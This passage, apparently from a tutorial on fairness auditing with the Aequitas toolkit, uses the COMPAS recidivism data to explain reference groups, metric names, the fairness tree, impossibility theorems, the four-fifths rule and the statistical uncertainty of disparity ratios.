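audit.disparity_plot(attribute="race", metrics=["fpr"])
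```

The last line plots the FPR disparities by race. According to the package page from Saleiro and colleagues, version 1.0 still includes the `Group` and `Bias` classes and uses the familiar formulas, so an auditor can use either approach.

### Choosing the reference group

The older library has three functions for computing disparities, which differ only in how they pick the denominator. `get_disparity_predefined_groups` uses a group that the auditor names for each attribute. `get_disparity_major_group` uses the largest group, and `get_disparity_min_metric` uses whichever group has the lowest value of the rate in question. For the FPR, they give:

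| Reference group | Its FPR | Disparity for Black defendants | Disparity for white defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen: white defendants | 23.5% | 1.91 | 1 |
| Chosen: Hispanic defendants | about 21% | 2.1 | about 1.1 |
| Largest: Black defendants | 44.8% | 1 | 0.52 |
| Lowest FPR of the six groups | below 19% | above 2.3 | above 1.2 |

The last row gives limits derived from ProPublica's totals. Subtracting Black and white defendants from those totals leaves 680 people in the four smaller groups who had no new arrest, and COMPAS flagged 128 of them (18.8%). At least one of the four groups must therefore have an FPR of 18.8% or lower.

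#### What the default does to COMPAS

By default, the command-line tool uses the largest group as the reference group. In Broward County that is Black defendants, so their disparities are all 1 and they pass every test by construction. White defendants fail, with an FPR disparity of 0.52 and an FNR disparity of 1.71. The Aequitas report lists the groups "unfairly affected" under each measure, and with this default it would list white defendants for an FPR about half that of Black defendants. A reader who looked only at the list could conclude the opposite of what ProPublica found.

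Swapping the two groups turns a disparity into its reciprocal (1 / 1.91 = 0.52) without changing the underlying data, and a ratio passes if and only if its reciprocal does. ProPublica wrote that COMPAS rated white reoffenders as low risk 70.5% more often than Black reoffenders, which is the FNR disparity of 0.59 with the groups reversed.

With three or more groups, the choice of reference group can change whether an attribute passes, as well as the direction of the disparity, because the toolkit compares each group only with the reference group. Suppose that three groups have FPRs of 20%, 24% and 28%. With the middle group as the reference, the disparities are 0.83 and 1.17, and the attribute passes. With the lowest group as the reference, they are 1.2 and 1.4, and the attribute fails because the audit now compares the 28% group with the 20% group.

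#### When each choice makes sense

If the audit is about a historically advantaged group, using that group as the reference gives the figures a clear meaning. Saleiro and colleagues call this the traditional approach. Using the largest group instead usually gives the steadiest denominators, because its rates are based on the most data, but a group's size has no particular connection with how well it is treated.

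Aequitas suggests using the group with the lowest rate as the reference when the auditor has no policy reason to choose a particular group. Every disparity is then at least 1, which makes the groups easy to rank, and the comparisons always include the widest gap in each rate. One drawback is that the reference group can change from one rate to the next. Between Black and white defendants alone, white defendants have the lower FPR and FOR, while Black defendants have the lower FNR and FDR, so an auditor reading across a row has to check the column that names the reference group for each rate. Another is that the lowest rate may belong to a tiny group. The example file has only 32 Asian and 18 Native American defendants, and if such a group had no false positives, the denominator would be zero and the disparity undefined.

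An auditor can choose the reference group differently for each attribute. In the audit of the model that picked 150 people for help, Saleiro and colleagues compared racial groups with white people, but compared age groups with the one that had the lowest FOR, 36- to 55-year-olds. The FOR was 6% for people aged 18 to 25 and 3% for that reference group, a disparity of 2.

An auditor can also compare a group with everyone outside it, as Yuan and Wang do. None of the three functions does this directly, but recoding race into two values, Black and not Black, makes it possible. For COMPAS, this raises the selection-rate disparity from 1.69 to 1.81, because the smaller groups taken together had a lower selection rate than white defendants. A reported disparity is therefore incomplete without its reference group, since two audits can get different values from the same data and formula.

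### "Statistical Parity" and other names

The largest disparity between Black and white defendants, 2.55, is for the PPR, the rate behind Aequitas's "Statistical Parity". Part of the gap comes from the sizes of the groups, because

PPR disparity = selection-rate disparity × (size of group / size of reference group).

For COMPAS, the PPR disparity is 1.69 × (3,696 / 2,454), or 1.69 × 1.51. If COMPAS had flagged Black and white defendants at the same rate, the disparity would still have been 1.51, and COMPAS would have failed "Statistical Parity".

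The results for Native American defendants show how misleading PPR disparity can be. COMPAS flagged 12 of the 18, a selection rate of 67%, the highest of any racial group. Their selection-rate disparity compared with white defendants is 1.92. But their PPR disparity is 12 / 854, or 0.014, which could suggest that COMPAS rarely flagged them. The toolkit's disparity charts would show this figure as 0.1, the lowest value they draw.

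Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* follows the more common usage, in which "statistical parity" is another name for demographic parity, or equal selection rates. Yuan and Wang also treat the two terms as synonyms, as does *Access Denied* (2025), a study of the data that auditors need. *Access Denied* measures the gap on recidivism data by subtraction, and a negative value means that Black defendants are more likely to be flagged. By that convention, the COMPAS result is 34.8% − 58.8%, or −24 percentage points. Equality is 0 on this scale, where Aequitas would give 1.

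| What is equal across groups | Name in Aequitas | Names elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Impact Parity; Proportional Parity in some reports | Statistical parity, demographic parity; disparate impact when expressed as a ratio |
| Share of all selected people | Statistical Parity; Equal Parity in some reports | Rarely used |
| FPR | FPR Parity | Predictive equality |
| TPR | TPR Parity | Equal opportunity |
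| FPR and TPR | Equalized Odds | Equalized odds |
| Precision (1 − FDR) | Precision Parity | Predictive parity |

"Predictive equality" and "predictive parity" are easily confused, but COMPAS fails predictive equality, with an FPR disparity of 1.91, and passes predictive parity, with a precision disparity of 1.06 (63.0% for Black defendants and 59.1% for white defendants).

The Aequitas walk-through also appears to confuse the names of the measures. It lists Statistical Parity among those on which men and women are roughly equal, but probably means equal selection rates. To pass Statistical Parity at τ = 0.8 with men as the reference group, at least 1,475 of the 3,317 people flagged would have to be women, and the file contains only 1,395 women.

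This also affects the verdict on the whole model, because Unsupervised Fairness requires a group to pass on both the PPR and the selection rate. If both disparities lie between 0.8 and 1.25, then by the formula above the group must be between 0.64 and 1.56 times the size of the reference group. The COMPAS file has only about a quarter as many women as men, so no model that flags anybody could pass overall with the default measures, even if it predicted every re-arrest correctly. An auditor who wants to use the overall verdict should therefore give `Fairness` a list of measures that suit the decision, and leave out Statistical Parity unless the aim is to give each group an equal share of the places.

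Everyday descriptions of accuracy can also be ambiguous. ProPublica wrote that COMPAS "correctly predicted recidivism" at roughly the same rate for both races, 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. These figures are precision, the share of flagged people who were re-arrested. Accuracy usually means the share of all predictions that were right, which is higher for white defendants (67.0%) than for Black defendants (63.8%).

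## Choosing which rate to compare

With Aequitas's default pass range, COMPAS passes on two of six rates and fails on the other four. Defenders and critics of the score could each support their case with correct numbers by publishing only the rates that favor it. Before looking at any results, an auditor should therefore write down which rate will decide the audit.

The note can be short, but it should state what the organisation does to the people it flags, whether that helps or hurts them, how many people it can act on, and which rate follows from those answers. It should also fix the reference group and the pass range, since either can change a verdict. The auditor still publishes the other rates. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), which evaluates one type of mitigation, warns that a study reporting only one measure can hide the trade-off practitioners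 most need to know about.

### The fairness tree

Before releasing Aequitas, Saleiro and colleagues had data scientists and policymakers try it on real projects. Both groups complained that there were too many measures and no guidance on how to connect them to their problem. The developers then worked with policymakers to create the "fairness tree", a flowchart for choosing a rate based on facts about the intervention.

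The tree first separates representation from errors. Representation concerns who gets selected, regardless of later outcomes. The auditor compares the predicted positive rate (PPR) if the aim is to select equal numbers from each group, or selection rates if the aim is to select in proportion to group size. Equal selection rates suit hiring or university admissions, where the law may require them, but *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) finds them difficult to justify for predictions of re-offending.

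If errors matter more, the next step depends on what a flag leads to. Detention or a fine hurts people whom the model flags by mistake, so the auditor looks at false positives. With housing assistance or extra tutoring, the people who lose out are those the model misses, so the auditor looks at false negatives. The organisation's capacity then settles the denominator:

| | Can act on a large share of people | Can act on only a small share |
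|---|---|---|
| A flag can hurt | False positive rate (FPR) | False discovery rate (FDR) |
| A flag helps | False negative rate (FNR) | False omission rate (FOR) |

COMPAS flagged 46% of defendants, and Broward County used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The fairness tree therefore leads to the FPR, on which Black defendants have a disparity of 1.91. If the county had used the same scores to offer drug treatment, the tree would have led to the FNR. White defendants would have been worse off, because COMPAS failed to flag 47.7% of the White defendants who were re-arrested, compared with 28.0% of the Black defendants who were. The model and data are the same in both cases, so an auditor who doesn't know what happens after a flag cannot choose a rate.

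The revised tree in *Case Study* (Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues, 2020) adds two rates that divide the number of mistakes by the size of the whole group, for organisations that care about the risk of a mistake to any member, whatever their outcome. For false positives, that gives 805 / 3,696, or 21.8%, for Black defendants and 14.2% for white defendants, a disparity of 1.53. Aequitas doesn't report this rate, but its output has the counts needed to calculate it. The revised tree also replaces the FOR for small programmes that help people, and the developers' first audit, described below, shows why.

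Singapore's AI Verify Foundation has adapted the tree for its testing toolkit. In its version, if the final decision relies heavily on the model, the auditor divides by the number of people the model flagged or didn't flag. Otherwise, the auditor divides by the number with each actual outcome. In the foundation's example of a hiring model whose output a person reviews, this leads to the true positive rate (TPR, or recall), the share of people with a positive outcome whom the model selects. The table in the foundation's guide swaps two definitions, describing the FNR as the share of wrong predictions among people with a negative outcome, so readers should use the formulas instead.

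### Whose answers count

People in different positions can use the same tree and choose different rates. *Determining Fairness Goals when Designing AI Systems* (Ghani, Rodolfa and Cheng, 2023) gives an example from a workshop on using the tree, in which a model chooses patients for diabetes screening. Missing a patient who has diabetes harms that patient. Screening someone who doesn't have it is roughly neutral for the patient but wastes the administrator's money. An administrator who thinks waste is the worse mistake will choose the FPR, while a patient will probably choose the FNR. Ghani and colleagues call the tree a starting point for a conversation between technical staff, policymakers and the people affected, not "the answer".

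Cheng's *What is the Fairness Tree?*, a guide to an interactive pilot version, includes members of the affected community among the intended users. It tells anyone unsure how to answer a question to follow one branch to the end, then the other, and rank the two results. openresearch.amsterdam's *Fairness Handbook* starts a step earlier, with the team working out which groups the system might harm and how before using a tree to pick the measure.

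If the administrator and the patients still disagree, the auditor can name both rates in advance and report a verdict on each. That is more honest than averaging the two rates into one score, because the disagreement is about whose losses matter more.

### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica and Northpointe had this kind of disagreement over COMPAS. ProPublica compared the FPR and the FNR and concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe replied that the right test is predictive parity, meaning equal precision and therefore equal FDRs, and that COMPAS passes it. The criminologist Anthony Flores and colleagues argued for calibration instead and found that COMPAS passes that test too.

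Chouldechova used an identity that links four of the quantities in an audit to show that, when base rates differ between groups, even a better score generally cannot satisfy everyone.

Take a group of N people with base rate p. Np of them have a positive outcome, and the model flags Np × (1 − FNR) of those. Among everyone flagged, false positives and true positives are in the ratio FDR to 1 − FDR, so the number of false positives is

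Np × (1 − FNR) × FDR / (1 − FDR).

Dividing by the N(1 − p) people with a negative outcome gives

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [FDR / (1 − FDR)] × (1 − FNR).

The COMPAS counts confirm it:

| | Black defendants | White defendants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| p / (1 − p) | 1,901 / 1,795 = 1.059 | 966 / 1,488 = 0.649 | 1.63 |
| FDR / (1 − FDR) | 805 / 1,369 = 0.588 | 349 / 505 = 0.691 | 0.85 |
| 1 − FNR | 1,369 / 1,901 = 0.720 | 505 / 966 = 0.523 | 1.38 |
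| Product, the FPR | 44.8% | 23.5% | 1.91 |

If the FDR and the FNR were the same for both groups, the last two ratios would be 1, but the FPR disparity would still be 1.63 because the base rates differ. With Barenstein's corrected base rates of 43% and 30%, the disparity would be about 1.76. The identity holds for any model and threshold, but it doesn't show why the base rates differ or whether re-arrest is a fair record of who committed a crime.

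Under the identity, a developer can still choose which rates are unequal. Suppose Northpointe had kept each group's FDR unchanged and lowered the FPR for Black defendants to 23.5%, the white rate. Their FNR would then have to rise from 28% to 62%, so COMPAS would miss more than twice as many of the Black defendants who were later re-arrested.

Another option is to give up on the FDR. Suppose a score had the same FPR and FNR for both groups, at the overall COMPAS levels of 32.3% and 37.4%. The disparities for Black defendants, with white defendants as the reference group, would change as follows:

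| Rate | COMPAS | With equal FPR and FNR |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 1.69 (fail) | 1.08 (pass) |
| FPR | 1.91 (fail) | 1 (pass) |
| FNR | 0.59 (fail) | 1 (pass) |
| FDR | 0.91 (pass) | 0.74 (fail) |
| FOR | 1.21 (pass) | 1.40 (fail) |

Every verdict is reversed. The flag would now be wrong for 33% of flagged Black defendants and 44% of flagged white defendants, and by Northpointe's test the score would be biased against white defendants.

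Both sides calculated correctly, so the choice depends on what a flag does. Chouldechova considered a simple sentencing policy in which everyone flagged gets the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among defendants who would not re-offend, the average difference in penalty between the groups is

(maximum penalty − minimum penalty) × (difference in FPR).

If a COMPAS flag added 100 days in jail, Black defendants who were not re-arrested would spend about 21 more days in jail, on average, than white defendants who were not re-arrested. This calculation doesn't use the FDR. ProPublica's measure is therefore the better guide to whom mistakes harm when a score helps decide who is detained. Northpointe's measure still matters to a judge, who needs a flag to mean the same thing for every defendant.

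Some of ProPublica's critics also objected to its cutoff, arguing that only scores above 7 should count as high risk. Chouldechova found large differences in error rates with that cutoff too. She added that such a high cutoff fits poorly with research estimates that a missed re-offender costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as a false alarm.

### The same conflict for scores

Chouldechova's result concerns flags. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar one for the scores themselves in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Apart from two special cases, no score can meet all three of their conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, the average score of people with a positive outcome is the same in every group, and so is the average score of people with a negative outcome.

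A short argument shows why. If a score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate. Call the average score m₁ among people with a positive outcome and m₀ among the rest. Then

p = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀, which rearranges to p × (1 − m₁) = (1 − p) × m₀.

If m₁ and m₀ are the same in two groups with different base rates, both sides of the equation must be zero. Then m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 0, so everyone with a positive outcome scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. The special cases are therefore equal base rates and perfect prediction.

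A model with no false positives can also have equal FPRs, FDRs and FNRs across groups with different base rates, because its FPR and FDR are zero in every group. If its FNRs are equal, its FORs will still differ with the base rates unless it makes no mistakes at all.

Resampling can equalize base rates in a dataset, but it doesn't change the population the data came from. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Sariola and colleagues (2026) tried resampling with hiring data. The result looked equal on the usual measures, but a disparity of about 10% remained when they measured it with data from an audit study.

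Equal selection rates and equal error rates also conflict, a pair that *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) examines. If two groups share an FPR and an FNR, the gap between their selection rates is

(difference in base rates) × (1 − FNR − FPR).

The second factor is zero only when the model flags people with positive and negative outcomes equally often, and such a model is useless as a predictor. But the product can still be small. In the COMPAS example with equal error rates, it was 12 percentage points × 0.30, or under 4 points, and the model easily passed the selection rate test.

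### How close to equal the rates can get

These theorems concern exact equality, whereas an Aequitas audit accepts any disparity from 0.8 to 1.25. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) took the base rates as given, let each measure differ between groups by a chosen tolerance, and worked out which combinations of FPR and FNR remained possible. They derived a formula for the FPR, FNR and overall accuracy, but had to search numerically when they replaced accuracy with precision. With a small margin of error, they found many models that met all three conditions despite moderate differences in base rates, and experiments on five real datasets supported this.

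The COMPAS base rates, 51.4% and 39.4%, leave room for such a compromise:

| | Black defendants | White defendants | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | 24% | 20% | 1.20 |
| FNR | 55% | 50% | 1.10 |
| FDR | 33.5% | 38.1% | 0.88 |
| FOR | 43.4% | 28.9% | 1.50 |

I chose the first two rows, and the other two follow from them and the base rates. The first three rates pass, but only because this hypothetical score misses at least half of the people who are re-arrested. Black defendants' false negative rate is nearly double their rate under COMPAS, and the false omission rate fails badly. I also can't tell from the arithmetic whether anyone could build such a score from the information in a COMPAS questionnaire.

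Later work has reached similar conclusions. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes a study of 18 real-world datasets in which many models were approximately fair on measures that conflict in theory, once a small disparity was allowed. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) calculates how much inequality must remain. For Kleinberg and colleagues' three conditions, the combined departures from the conditions must be at least the difference in base rates multiplied by the score's average error. If base rates differ by 12 points and scores are off by 0.4 on average, the departures must add up to at least 0.048. This minimum is small when base rates are similar or predictions are accurate, and an auditor can estimate it before deciding what to require of a model.

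Bell and colleagues suggest that a difference of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points in the FPR may be acceptable, depending on the use. Aequitas uses ratios, which can lead to a very different conclusion. For example, FPRs of 5% and 10% are only 5 points apart, but their ratio is 2. Measuring differences in points also affects Bell and colleagues' finding that a smaller capacity *k* can leave more feasible models. When an organisation selects very few people, the FNR is close to 100% and the FPR close to zero in almost any group, so the differences in points are small no matter how the model treats people.

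### Three audits from 2018

Saleiro and colleagues tried out their tree on three models for public agencies.

The recidivism model was meant to help a large US city, later named as Los Angeles, offer support to people who repeatedly pass through its courts and jails. From records on 1.5 million people, the team selected about 400,000 with repeated contact and predicted who would return within six months. The team built several hundred models, fitting each to earlier data and testing it on the following six months. The city could prepare plans for 150 people. Of the 150 people the chosen model ranked highest, 73% returned, compared with 43% when the city ranked people by how many recent contacts they had with the system, and 4.4% for people picked at random.

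Because the intervention helps people and reaches only 150 of them, the team followed the fairness tree to the false omission rate (FOR). The model passed for men and women, but its FOR was 1.6 times as high for African Americans as for white people (5.6% against 3.5%) and 1.3 times as high for Hispanic people (4.4%). The team reported that the city's existing method was more biased than the model on both the FOR and the false discovery rate (FDR).

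The HIV model predicted which patients would drop out of care. It used eight years of records on about 1,600 patients at one clinic and counted patients as retained if they had at least two appointments 90 days apart within a year. The clinic could offer help to about 10% of patients. The chosen model improved on rules that imitated a clinician's judgement by 20% to 50%. Again the intervention was helpful, so the team looked at the FOR and the FNR. It found a high FNR for patients aged 18 to 25, a high-risk group in that city, and concluded that the model was less biased than the rules. The published FORs support this for race but not for sex:

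| | Clinician-style rules | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 10% | 8.9% |
| Women | 6.4% | 5.7% |
| Disparity, men to women | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| White patients | 10.7% | 8.6% |
| African American patients | 7.7% | 7.2% |
| Disparity, white to African American | 1.39 | 1.19 |

The model improved on the rules by missing fewer men and fewer women, but men were no better off relative to women. Aequitas defines bias as a ratio between groups, so by that definition the model was just as biased as the rules.

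The third model predicted which police officers would be involved in an adverse incident, such as an unjustified use of force, in the next year. It used more than 20 million records from 15 years. The department could offer training or counselling to 10% of its officers. The model identified 10% to 15% more of the high-risk officers than the department's existing system, with a 40% lower FPR. The department piloted it in 2016 and deployed it in November 2017.

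Here the team examined both the FDR and the FOR. It doesn't explain why, but a flag can plausibly harm an officer's reputation, and a missed warning can harm the public. The FDR was unfavourable to divorced officers and, to a lesser extent, African American officers. The FOR was slightly unfavourable to both these groups, to women and to officers of unknown race. The paper's selection-rate figures for this study repeat those of the recidivism study word for word, including an age comparison for "the top 150". They are presumably a copying mistake and aren't reliable as results about police officers.

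### When almost nobody can be selected

We can learn almost nothing about the model from the recidivism audit's main finding, the FOR disparity of 1.6. Rodolfa and colleagues report that 18,374 of 415,614 people had a new case or jail booking within six months, including 109 of the 150 people selected. The FNR was therefore 99.4%. The FOR was 18,265 / 415,464, or 4.40%, almost the same as the base rate of 4.42%.

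Any other list of 150 would have given nearly the same FOR:

| How the 150 were chosen | Number who returned | FOR |
|---|---|---|
| At random | about 7 | 4.42% |
| The city's existing method | about 65 | 4.41% |
| The model | 109 | 4.40% |
| Perfect prediction | 150 | 4.39% |

The general formula is

FOR = (base rate − selection rate × precision) / (1 − selection rate),

so the FOR approaches the base rate as the selection rate approaches zero. This happens in each group separately, and a disparity in the FOR becomes a disparity in base rates.

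The shares that Saleiro and colleagues report imply that about 90,000 of the people were African American and about 54,000 were white. The FOR disparity would have been about 1.56 if all 150 places had gone to African Americans who returned, and about 1.74 if all had gone to white people who returned. Both figures are above the limit of 1.25, so no list of 150 names could have passed. To reach 1.25 by selecting more African Americans, the city would have needed nearly 1,200 additional places, all filled by people who returned. The claim that the city's existing method was more biased on the FOR is also weak, since the method could hardly affect that number.

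Two of the toolkit's developers reached this conclusion in the 2020 paper. They and their co-authors wrote that equal FORs are not a meaningful goal for such a small programme, and switched to recall. They reasoned that a programme that can't serve everyone in need should at least serve people who reflect how need is distributed across groups. Recall was 0.66% for white people and 0.81% for the group with the highest rate. It was similar for Black and white people, but Hispanic people were considerably under-represented. The worst-served racial group was therefore African Americans when the audit used the FOR, but Hispanic people when it used recall.

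The 2020 paper also gives an independent check on what the FOR had measured. One option the researchers offered the city set recall in proportion to each group's base rate, with targets of 1.04% for Black people, 0.80% for Hispanic people and 0.66% for white people. The base rates for Black and Hispanic people were therefore 1.58 and 1.21 times the rate for white people, close to the FOR disparities of 1.6 and 1.3 that the 2018 audit had reported.

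The 2018 tree works better for small programmes that can hurt people than for small programmes that help them, because the FDR is calculated only among those selected. Even if an agency fines very few people, the share fined by mistake still depends on the model. The corresponding rate for a helpful programme, the FOR, is calculated among the hundreds of thousands of people not selected, so the model has almost no effect on it.

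There's no fixed capacity at which the FOR becomes useless. In the HIV study, about 10% of appointments had no follow-up. If the clinic flagged 10% of all appointments with the chosen model's reported precision of 24%, the overall FOR would be about 8.4%, which still mostly reflects the base rate. An auditor can check for this by comparing the base-rate disparity with the FOR disparity, and can use recall instead if the two are nearly the same.

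The Los Angeles researchers had a good reason to change their rate after the first audit. An auditor who does this should also publish the result for the original rate and explain the change, so that readers can judge whether the same reason would have applied if the first result had been more welcome.

### A rate or its complement

Recall and the FNR add up to 100%, so if one is exactly equal across groups, the other is too. But the ratio between groups can be very different for the two metrics. In Los Angeles, recalls of 0.81% and 0.66% have a ratio of 1.23, close to the upper limit of the pass range, while the corresponding FNRs, 99.19% and 99.34%, have a ratio of 0.998. Even if one group's recall had been ten times another's, say 1% and 0.1%, the FNR would have passed.

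The FOR has the same problem in reverse, which is why the recidivism model failed on the FOR but passed on its complement. If an error rate is below 20% in every group, its complement must pass, because every group's success rate is then between 80% and 100%. A vendor who reported only success rates could pass with an error rate of 1% in one group and 19% in another.

With COMPAS, switching to the complement doesn't change any of the four error-rate verdicts, because none of the rates is close to 0% or 100%. For example, the FPR disparity is 1.91 and the disparity in its complement, the true negative rate, is 0.72, and both fail.

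Subtracting the rates, as AI Verify does for most of its measures, avoids the contradiction, because the recidivism model's gap between African Americans and white people is 2.1 percentage points for both the FOR and its complement. But subtraction gives a recall gap of only 0.15 percentage points in Los Angeles, which looks trivial even though the programme's overall recall is only about 0.6%. The ratio of recalls is more informative for a small programme that helps people, and the auditor's advance note should specify that ratio, because almost any list could pass a test for "equal FNR".

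## Judging whether a measured gap is large, certain and informative

COMPAS fails Aequitas's false positive rate test because the disparity for Black defendants is 1.91, above the limit of 1.25. That limit comes from employment law, and the disparity would have been somewhat different with another year's defendants. The verdict also assumes that unequal error rates indicate a fault in the score, which they may not.

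### Where the 0.8 comes from

US regulators adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 for hiring, promotion and similar employment decisions. Federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact" (US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024). An employer can still defend the selection practice by showing that it is a valid test of who can do the job.

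The legal ratio always has the highest rate as its denominator, so it can't exceed 1 and the rule needs no upper limit. Aequitas needs an upper limit because its users can choose any reference group. For selection rates, using the group with the lowest rate as the reference comes closest to the legal test, because it also compares the highest and lowest rates.

The agencies can depart from the 80% threshold in either direction. Suppose an employer hires four of five men and three of five women. The ratio is 0.75, but hiring one more woman would have made it 1, and the rule makes an exception for gaps that rest on small numbers and aren't statistically significant. If a much larger employer hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.9, but chance would almost never produce such a gap, and 500 more women would have jobs if the rates were equal. The agencies may treat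 this as adverse impact, because smaller differences can count if they are significant "in both statistical and practical terms". Aequitas uses the 80% threshold without these exceptions.

Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, object to using the 80% ratio as a general test of fairness. A disparate-impact case in a US court starts with statistical evidence, and the parties may dispute which populations to compare. In a case about whether a Brooklyn fire service hires too few women, for example, they might disagree over whether to compare its staff with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York. The employer can then argue that the practice is necessary for the business, and it may have to show that no workable alternative would discriminate less. Courts also give more weight to significance tests than to the ratio, which regulators with limited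 resources use outside court. Passing or failing a toolkit's test therefore doesn't establish whether a model is legal.

Watkins and colleagues criticise Aequitas in particular for describing its range as in line with the 80% rule while applying it to measures the rule never covered, such as the FPR. They praise Fairlearn for suggesting no threshold, but they also mention a data scientist who looked for one there, found none, and took the 80% from AI Fairness 360 instead. Leaving out a default evidently doesn't make people think harder about the limit. It seems better to keep 0.8 as a convention and require the auditor to justify it for each decision.

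The four-fifths rule may not last much longer in employment law. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on inadvertent discrimination in hiring, presumably the ones that contain the rule. Rescinding them would not repeal the disparate-impact provisions of the Civil Rights Act. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, argues that those provisions remain one of the few existing ways to hold employers accountable for automated hiring systems. An auditor who cites the four-fifths rule should check whether it is still in force.

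### What a ratio means in people

A ratio must be converted into a number of people before anyone can judge whether it is large. Suppose two models both have an FPR ratio of 1.25, exactly at the limit. The first has FPRs of 40% and 50%, so for every thousand people who should not be flagged, it wrongly flags 100 more in the worse-off group. The second has FPRs of 0.4% and 0.5%, so it wrongly flags only one more. Both gaps may matter little if a flag leads to a phone call, but even the smaller one deserves attention if a flag leads to a month in jail.

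COMPAS flagged 805 Black defendants who had no new arrest. It would have flagged 421 of them at the rate for white defendants with no new arrest, so the disparity of 1.91 amounts to 384 more people flagged in Broward County over two years of scoring. Reporting this number beside the ratio lets readers who disagree about the 1.25 threshold judge the gap themselves.

### How much of a gap could be chance

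ProPublica's counts are complete for the defendants in its file, so there is no sampling uncertainty about how COMPAS scored them. Uncertainty arises when an auditor uses those counts to judge COMPAS in general, or to predict how it will score next year's defendants, because a different set of defendants would have given slightly different rates.

The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies for this reason. Auditors usually calculate it for the logarithm of a ratio, because ratios are lopsided: 0.5 and 2 are equally serious departures from 1, and their logarithms are equally far from zero. If one group has x₁ errors among n₁ people and the other has x₂ among n₂, then

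standard error of ln(disparity) = √(1/x₁ − 1/n₁ + 1/x₂ − 1/n₂).

For the FPR of Black and white defendants, this is

√(1/805 − 1/1,795 + 1/349 − 1/1,488) = 0.0537.

The logarithm of 1.91 is 0.648. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives 0.543 to 0.753, and converting back gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.72 to 2.12. (With many repeated samples, about 95% of the intervals calculated in this way would contain the true ratio.) The other error rates work the same way:

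| Rate | Disparity | 95% interval | Position relative to 0.8–1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | 1.91 | 1.72 to 2.12 | Entirely above |
| False negative rate (FNR) | 0.59 | 0.53 to 0.65 | Entirely below |
| False discovery rate (FDR) | 0.91 | 0.82 to just under 1 | Entirely inside |
| False omission rate (FOR) | 1.21 | 1.09 to 1.34 | Partly above |

The intervals show that the two failures and the pass on the false discovery rate (FDR) are secure. Aequitas also records a pass on the false omission rate (FOR), but that result is uncertain because the data fit a true disparity of 1.1 about as well as one of 1.3.

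An interval like this accounts only for chance. ProPublica's mistake with the follow-up window moved the FDR by 8 to 10 points in each group, whereas chance would explain only 2 or 3.

### Small groups, and why "not significant" isn't "fair"

In an invented group of 30 defendants, 18 have no new arrest, and COMPAS flags 6 of those 18. The FPR is 33.3%, and the disparity with white defendants is 1.42. The standard error is 0.337, about six times as large as before, and the interval runs from 0.73 to 2.75. The group fails Aequitas's test, but if COMPAS had flagged one fewer of the 18, the disparity would have been 1.18 and the group would have passed.

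This gap is not statistically significant, because the interval contains 1. But the interval also contains 2.5, so the data can't rule out a gap much worse than the one ProPublica reported. With only 18 people, a significance test would often miss a real difference. Suppose the group's true FPR were 44.8%, the same as for Black defendants. The result would be significant only if COMPAS flagged at least 8 of the 18. It would flag fewer about 40% of the time, and the audit would then miss a gap as large as ProPublica's.

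Statisticians call that 60% the power of the test. To have 80% power against a disparity of exactly 1.25, an auditor needs about 820 people with a negative outcome in each group if the FPRs are 25% and 31%. If the FPRs are 2.5% and 3.1%, the auditor needs about 11,000 in each group, because the precision of the measured disparity depends mainly on the number of errors rather than the number of people. An organisation that wants a clean result could therefore audit a small sample and report that it found no significant differences.

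The formula fails when a group has no errors, because it divides by zero, but the count still limits how high the true error rate could plausibly be. If COMPAS had flagged none of the 18, the true FPR could plausibly have been as high as 15%, because at that rate the chance of flagging none of 18 people is about one in twenty.

An auditor should therefore check whether the whole interval lies on one side of the pass range's limits. The audit has established a gap if the interval is entirely outside the range, and has established that the groups are close enough by the chosen standard if it is entirely inside. Otherwise the result is undecided, and the auditor needs more data. The EEOC's rules take the same approach when numbers are too small to be reliable, and allow evidence from a longer period or from the same procedure used elsewhere.

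### The significance and group-size options in Aequitas

Aequitas doesn't have an "undecided" verdict, but the significance tests in its `Bias` class give a p-value for each comparison. This is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one in the data if the true rates were equal. The default significance level (`alpha`) is 0.05, and the `mask_significance` setting replaces the p-values with true or false. Switching that setting off is worthwhile because the mask makes a p-value of 0.049 look the same as one of 0.000001.

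A disparity can differ significantly from 1 and still fall within the pass range of 0.8 to 1.25, as the disparity in false omission rate (FOR) between Black and white defendants does. A disparity can also fall outside that range without differing significantly from 1, as it does for the invented group of 30.

The plotting functions also have a `min_group_size` option, which hides groups below a chosen share of the dataset. The Aequitas walk-through sets it to 5% for COMPAS and reports that only two of the six racial groups remain. That can't be right, because 5% of the file is 361 people and the Hispanic and "other" groups have 1,014 between them, so at least one of those must also remain. The walk-through should probably have reported that two groups disappear, the Asian group (32 defendants) and the Native American group (18).

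A share of the dataset is an awkward way to set a minimum group size. A 5% minimum would allow groups of ten in a file of 200 patients, far too few to audit, but in a file of 1.5 million it would hide any group under 75,000, including groups with plenty of data. Whether a group is large enough depends on the denominator of the rate in question, which for the FPR is the number of group members with a negative outcome.

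Neither option changes the verdicts. According to the Aequitas reference pages, the minimum size applies only to the charts, and the functions that compute the verdicts use the disparities and tau. A group of eighteen people can therefore make a model fail the audit even when the charts leave that group out.

### Testing many groups at once

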